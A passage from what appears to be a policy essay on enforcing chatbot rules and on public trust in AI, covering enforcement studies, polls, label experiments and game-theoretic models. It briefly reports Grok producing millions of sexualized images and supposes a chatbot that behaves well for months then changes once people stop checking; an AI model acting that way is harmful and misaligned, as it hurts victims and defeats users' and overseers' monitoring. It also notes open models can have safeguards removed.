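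A 2019 US settlement changed a product more directly. Google agreed to pay $170 million over YouTube's collection of children's data, and YouTube then stopped showing personalized ads on videos made for children. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that, as a result, channels aimed at children earned less and produced about 13 percent fewer videos.

In the best-designed study here, David Lang and colleagues compared searches in US states that required age checks on pornography sites with a weighted average of searches in states that did not. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 percent, while searches for a large rival that did not comply rose by 48 percent. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by about 24 percent. These results show that enforcing a rule against only some companies can send users to the others. The study could not separate children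 from adults, so it does not show how many children the laws protected.

Researchers could soon run a similar study on chatbots. S9051B takes effect on January 1, 2027, and exempts conduct toward users who are physically outside New York. Testers could send the same prompts from teen accounts in New York and Pennsylvania, before and after that date. The effect of the law would be roughly

(N₁ − N₀) − (P₁ − P₀),

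where *N* and *P* are the rates of prohibited replies in the two states, before (0) and after (1). If the rate fell from 40 to 10 percent in New York and from 42 to 35 percent in Pennsylvania, the estimate would be a fall of 23 points. Subtracting Pennsylvania's change removes improvements that providers were making anyway. But if a provider changed its chatbot everywhere to comply with New York's law, the formula would give about zero even though the law had worked very well. Testers should therefore also note when each provider changed its product and what it said about the reason.

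### Staff, evasion and open models

Cases move slowly partly because regulators have few staff. The EU's AI Office had about 125 employees in 2025 to cover the whole AI Act, while the companies it oversees employ many thousands. Under the DSA, the Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on December 3, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A provider could replace its model several times in those 31 months. Some of the delay exists because companies have a right to answer the evidence, and more staff would not remove it. Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom order a provider to take temporary measures in urgent cases. That would suit a failure like Grok's, where most of the harm happened within weeks.

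Users can also get around the rules. When ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy in 2023, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that hide their location. Programmers are better at getting around restrictions than most people, and a 13-year-old may not try. Providers sometimes comply when a regulator persists. Ofcom (2026) reported that a pornography site introduced age checks as it was fined £730,000.

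Open models are harder to regulate because anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it at home. A regulator can act against a business that sells access to such a model, but no company controls a private copy. Criminal laws against abusive images still apply to the user, but the police must first learn of the offence.

This limits what enforcement can achieve but doesn't make it pointless. If a perfect safeguard had stopped all 3 million of Grok's images, and users had made a tenth of them with open models instead, there would still have been 2.7 million fewer. Grok was also unusually harmful because it took no skill to use and could post the images publicly, where the victims and their friends would see them. A determined abuser would probably have found another tool, but many people who typed a request under a stranger's photograph would not have installed software to do it.

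Companion chatbots may be different, because a teenager who loses access to one was usually attached to it. Some of the minors who left Character.AI may have moved to smaller apps with weaker safeguards and no assets a court could seize. When a large provider withdraws, regulators should check where its younger users go and test those apps next.

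## Whether oversight sustains public trust

The White House commitments named public trust as an aim alongside safety and security. A regulator can make a chatbot safer without increasing public trust if no one notices the change, and advertising can lead people to trust a chatbot that is dangerous.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Philosophers disagree about what trust is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as reduced monitoring, a practical definition that suits chatbots. By this definition, the less people check what a chatbot tells them, the more they trust it. Reliance means using a chatbot for something that matters, with or without checking what it says.

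Imagine a bookkeeper who has a chatbot draft letters to clients. Each draft saves her 10 minutes, but one in 20 contains an error that would take an hour to put right if it reached the client. She can catch every error by reading the draft for 2 minutes. If she didn't read the drafts, errors would cost her an average of

0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes

per letter, so she reads them all and still saves 8 minutes each time. She relies on the chatbot every day and does not trust it. If a pollster asks about AI companies, she may also be thinking about her personal data or her job. She can say that she distrusts them without contradicting herself.

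If oversight cut the error rate to one in 100, she would lose only 0.6 minutes per letter to errors and could sensibly stop reading the drafts. If an advertisement convinced her that the rate had fallen when it hadn't, she would save 2 minutes of reading per letter but lose 3 minutes to errors.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects the goal of raising trust. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she says in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, because people should trust the trustworthy and no one else. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him too much. Parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they thought it riskier than measles made the opposite mistake.

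O'Neill's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* adds that polls record attitudes to whole categories, while people have to judge particular cases. Someone who distrusts bank managers in general can have good reason to trust one of them. A poll about AI likewise cannot show whether people distinguish a chatbot that handles a crisis well from one that handles it badly.

O'Neill thinks that audits and other forms of accountability can give organizations a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence about whom to trust. An audit that only the regulator reads could still motivate good behavior, but it wouldn't give the public that evidence. According to a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, we need trust "precisely because all guarantees are incomplete." Even a published audit would leave some need for trust, since no number of test conversations can prove a chatbot safe.

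### What people tell pollsters

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting network KPMG. The survey ran online between November 2024 and January 2025. Two-thirds of respondents used AI regularly, but 54 percent were wary of trusting it. In advanced economies 39 percent trusted AI, compared with 57 percent in emerging ones.

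The researchers had surveyed 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Trust had since fallen in most of them, and worry had grown. In Brazil, the share of people worried about AI rose from half to three-quarters. The questions covered AI in general, including its use in healthcare and hiring, so the answers are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, asking about their confidence in companies and in government. The polling company Gallup asks a similar question about businesses every year, most recently in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) gives the exact wording of Gallup's question.

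| Question | Sample | Latest answer | Earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively | Pew, 5,119 adults, February 2026 | 67% have little or none | 62% in 2024 |
| Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew, same survey | 59% have little or none | 59% in 2024 |
| "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" | Gallup, 3,270 adults, May 2026 | 27% trust them a lot or some | 21% in 2023, 31% in 2025 |

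The 2025 figure comes from a survey of 3,007 adults, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025). Chance alone could produce a change of about 2 points between samples of this size, or somewhat more because Gallup weights its answers, so the 4-point fall is probably real. Trust fell much further among adults under 30, from 30 to 20 percent. A Pew survey in October 2026 found that more Americans had come to worry that AI was moving too fast, according to Park's *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (2026).

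Confidence in government regulation of AI seems to depend heavily on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the share of people with little or no confidence in it rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans. Even a very effective chatbot law could therefore affect public confidence less than an election.

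None of the three questions mentions chatbots or the people who use them. A June 2026 CNN poll came closer. According to Good Morning America, 69 percent of Americans said they trust companies developing AI tools only "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users.

The wording of a survey question can greatly change the answers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. When Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, slightly more than half chose that answer, and only 9 percent said AI did more good. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 34 percent expected more good and 55 percent more harm, leaving far fewer people undecided. More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, so that finding is solid, but the 9 percent figure is hard to interpret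 without knowing the question.

Meanwhile, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, and about a quarter use them daily. The real increase may be larger, because the 2024 figure includes anyone who had ever used a chatbot, even those who tried one and gave up.

Many users know that chatbots make mistakes. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57 percent of Americans who get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Even so, the share of Americans getting news this way has risen since 2025.

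Some of these users may check the answers, as the bookkeeper does. But two-thirds of the employees in the Melbourne study said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half had made mistakes at work because of AI. These employees trust AI a good deal by the monitoring definition, even if they tell pollsters otherwise.

Psychiatric Times' *Why Do Chatbots Make So Many Mistakes?* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that people have "a very high degree of trust in ChatGPT," though it "should be the tech that you don't trust that much."

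### What survey correlations cannot show

Gillespie and colleagues also modeled what predicts trust in AI. The strongest predictor was institutional, meaning whether people thought current laws and safeguards were adequate and had confidence in the organizations that develop and use AI. These opinions all came from the same people in the same survey, so a third factor could cause both their views of institutions and their trust in AI. The finding therefore doesn't establish that better laws would produce more trust.

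Suppose 100 people are trusting by temperament and 100 are wary. Of the trusting people, 80 percent think AI laws are adequate and 70 percent trust AI. Of the wary people, 20 percent think the laws are adequate and 30 percent trust AI. Within each group, opinions of the law have no effect on trust in AI. Yet in the combined sample, 62 percent of those who think the laws are adequate trust AI, compared with 38 percent of the rest. A poll would show this 24-point gap even though changing someone's opinion of the law would not change their trust in AI.

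Trust could also shape opinions about regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to predict support for slowing AI development or banning some kinds of it from trust in AI, companies and government. Influence in either direction is plausible, and a single survey cannot show which opinion came first.

Two other findings from the Melbourne study make the simple reading less likely. Most people did not know of any laws or policies applying to AI, so their opinion of those laws probably reflects a more general attitude. And in the 17 countries surveyed twice, trust declined even though opinions of the law did not change overall. Gillespie and colleagues think trust probably declined because people had seen more of AI's limitations.

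Four in five respondents also said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that had safeguards such as human oversight or independent assurance. They were predicting their own behavior, and hardly anyone would say that an independent check would make them trust a system less. KPMG, whose member firms sell assurance, helped fund the study, though the university team says it worked independently.

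Trends over time have similar problems. Gallup surveyed Americans in May 2025 and May 2026, before and after the scandal over Grok's sexualized images, and found that trust in businesses' use of AI had declined. But the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73 to 79 percent over the same period, so worries about work could explain the decline just as well.

Pollsters could isolate the effect of a scandal by asking a panel every week how much it trusts several named chatbots. If trust in Grok fell by 20 points after a failure and trust in its rivals fell by 5, people would be distinguishing between the products to some extent. If trust in all of them fell by 20, safer providers would have lost as much trust as xAI.

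### Experiments with labels

In an experiment, researchers can control who sees a safety label, which avoids many of these problems. The results so far conflict.

Scharowski et al. (2023) surveyed 302 people and held 12 interviews for *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*. Labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy but would do less for worries about performance, which is the main concern when a chatbot might mishandle a suicidal teenager.

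By contrast, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among participants who trusted the organization that issued the seal. In the United States, two-thirds of adults doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, so a federal seal might reassure few of them, and whom it reassured could change with the president. The study's participants also wanted verification seals more than any other kind, although they understood them least.

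Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word did not significantly change how participants judged three scenarios, but those who read about "trustworthy" AI thought the technology would be easier to use and credited it with more goodwill.

The study could have missed a modest effect on those judgments. With about 239 people in each group, chance could produce a difference of up to about 9 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

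*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a "trust tipping point" that may explain the conflicting results. On this theory, a label raises trust in a system whose trustworthiness is below some threshold but adds nothing above it. Labels would then raise trust most in weaker products, so it would be especially important for the issuer to refuse to label bad ones.

A label may also increase the loss of trust when a system later fails. OwnYourAI summarizes research in which users' trust in unreliable systems fell more sharply if the systems were certified, because certification had raised users' expectations. This account is secondhand, so it deserves less weight than the other studies. If it is right, a regulator that certifies an unreliable chatbot risks a bigger loss of trust when the chatbot fails.

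### Users, developers and regulators as players

Researchers can also study the problem with game theory, which works out what people would do if they responded only to their own gains and losses. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models users who decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers who decide whether to follow the rules, and regulators who decide whether to enforce them. The model is evolutionary, so more successful strategies spread through each group.

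*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) sets out the users' payoffs in a game of this kind. Someone who adopts a safe system gains a benefit *b*, while someone who adopts an unsafe one gets ε*b*, where ε is at most 1 and can be negative. Staying away is worth nothing. If a share *q* of developers follow the rules, adopting a system pays when

qb + (1 − q)εb > 0.

If an unsafe system does four times as much harm as a safe one does good (ε = −4), users should adopt only if more than 80 percent of developers comply. If an unsafe system is half as useful as a safe one (ε = 0.5), users should adopt even if no developer complies. This may help explain why people use chatbots they distrust. An unsafe chatbot can still be useful for drafting letters, but it could be disastrous for a teenager in crisis. In the model, "trust" means adoption, which is closer to reliance in this section's terms.

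Regulators also need a reason to do their job. In this invented example, a regulator gains 10 points in budget and prestige when people use the products it oversees, and loses 4 when it enforces the rules.

| Situation | Regulator's payoff if it enforces | Payoff if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Users adopt the products regardless | 6 | 10 |
| Users adopt regardless, but the government pays 5 for good enforcement | 11 | 10 |
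| Users adopt only if the regulator is known to enforce | 6 | 0 |
| The same, but enforcement costs 12 | −2 | 0 |

When users adopt the products whether or not the regulator acts, the regulator does better by doing nothing, and developers have no reason to comply. *Trust AI Regulation?* identifies two solutions. Governments can reward regulators that do a good job, which produces some trustworthy development and some user trust as long as AI is not too risky for users. Alternatively, users can base their trust on how effective the regulators are, which works as long as regulation does not cost too much.

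The second solution would be difficult for users because they would need to know how well each regulator performs. Most people in the Melbourne survey did not even know which laws applied. If Americans' confidence in regulation depends mainly on which party holds the presidency, a regulator gains little by improving. Journalists, schools and app stores could track regulators' records for users, and parents could then take their advice.

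Models of AI governance have also mostly treated encounters between users and developers as one-off events. *Trust or Check?* models repeated encounters, so users can decide when to stop checking and developers can adapt in response. This is closer to real chatbot use, where a product that behaves well for months may change once people stop paying attention.

### When a safeguard reassures too much

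The Youth AI Safety Institute warned that ChatGPT for Teens could give parents "false confidence." A weak safeguard can leave a child worse off than no safeguard if it replaces something better.

Suppose a father who reads his daughter's chats would notice half of any crises, and automatic alerts would catch a fifth. If he keeps reading and the two methods work independently, together they catch

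1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 60 percent.

If the alerts reassure him so much that he stops reading, he learns of only 20 percent of crises. Even if he keeps reading, his daughter is less safe than she was without the alerts once his own chance of noticing a crisis falls below 37.5 percent.

Whether parents should keep checking depends on how well the alerts work, which OpenAI and the institute dispute. If the alerts caught 90 percent of crises, the father could stop reading altogether, and his daughter would be both safer and freer to write in private.

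The wording of a label could reduce the danger. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) draws on persuasion research to explain that people may treat a label as a quick cue or as a prompt to weigh a product's strengths and weaknesses. A badge reading "Safe for teens" encourages parents to treat it as a quick cue, while "Alerts begin about three hours after you link accounts and can miss emergencies" gives them information they can act on that evening.

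Audits raise the same problem. Under Adam's Law, a provider can pass an audit without the auditor talking to the chatbot. If the provider then advertises that it passed, parents may reasonably assume that someone tested how the chatbot responds to children.

### When honesty lowers trust

Incident reports may make products safer while making people trust them less. O'Neill observes that organizations became more accountable over twenty or thirty years while polls generally showed trust in them declining. Other social changes may have contributed, so this does not show that accountability reduces trust. She attributes the decline partly to bad behavior by some organizations and partly to the fact that accountability often produces information only experts can use. The press also reports failures far more often than people doing their jobs properly.

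A company that voluntarily publishes its chatbot's failures could lose customers to a less safe rival that doesn't. Suppose one provider reports 40 serious failures in 40 million crisis conversations, while its rival has 400 in the same number of conversations and reports none. Most parents would probably choose the rival, whose chatbot fails ten times as often. If a law required both companies to publish comparable figures, trust in chatbots might still fall, but parents would have a reason to choose the safer one.

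Some loss of trust is also useful. About 20 percent of US adults use chatbots for medical advice, according to Gottfried and colleagues. If an incident report persuades some of them to check a dose with a pharmacist, they are safer because they trust the chatbot less. But a frightening report could drive away people whom a good chatbot would have helped, much as false fears about the vaccine led parents to risk measles. Reporting each product's failure rate, as suggested earlier, would help people judge how much to trust it.

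### Choosing a measure of success

Suppose two chatbots are equally popular but one is much safer, and a government is choosing whether to put a reassuring label on both or publish test results that distinguish them.

| | Trust the safer chatbot | Trust the more dangerous one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either policy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reassuring label on both | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Published test results | 70% | 30% | 50% |

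A government that wants the public to trust AI more would choose the label, and a survey would show that average trust had risen. The same survey would show no benefit from publishing the test results, even if publishing them had led many people to stop trusting the dangerous product.

Companies and governments that mainly want people to adopt AI could measure adoption by counting users. Use has so far grown while stated trust has remained low, which weakens the argument that providers need oversight to attract customers. Trust may matter more for higher-stakes decisions, such as whether a hospital lets patients use a chatbot.

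People who mainly want to prevent harm should measure how often chatbots fail in realistic tests and count repeat incidents. A safeguard that works protects a teenager whether or not she has heard of it, so for this purpose a poll of public trust is nearly irrelevant.

O'Neill's view calls for a measure of how well people place their trust. If *t*ₛ is the share of people who trust the safer product and *t*ᵤ the share who trust the more dangerous one, the simplest measure is

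D = tₛ − tᵤ.

In the example, *D* stays at zero under the reassuring label and rises to 40 points when the government publishes the test results. Researchers can apply the same idea to individual answers by comparing how often users accept correct and incorrect ones. A user who accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 80 percent of incorrect ones barely distinguishes between them.

A regulator could measure *D* fairly easily by asking users of several chatbots how often they check the replies and whether they would let a child use the product alone, then comparing the answers with test results for the same versions. It should also track the test results separately, because *D* could be high in a market where every chatbot was dangerous and people trusted the worst ones least.
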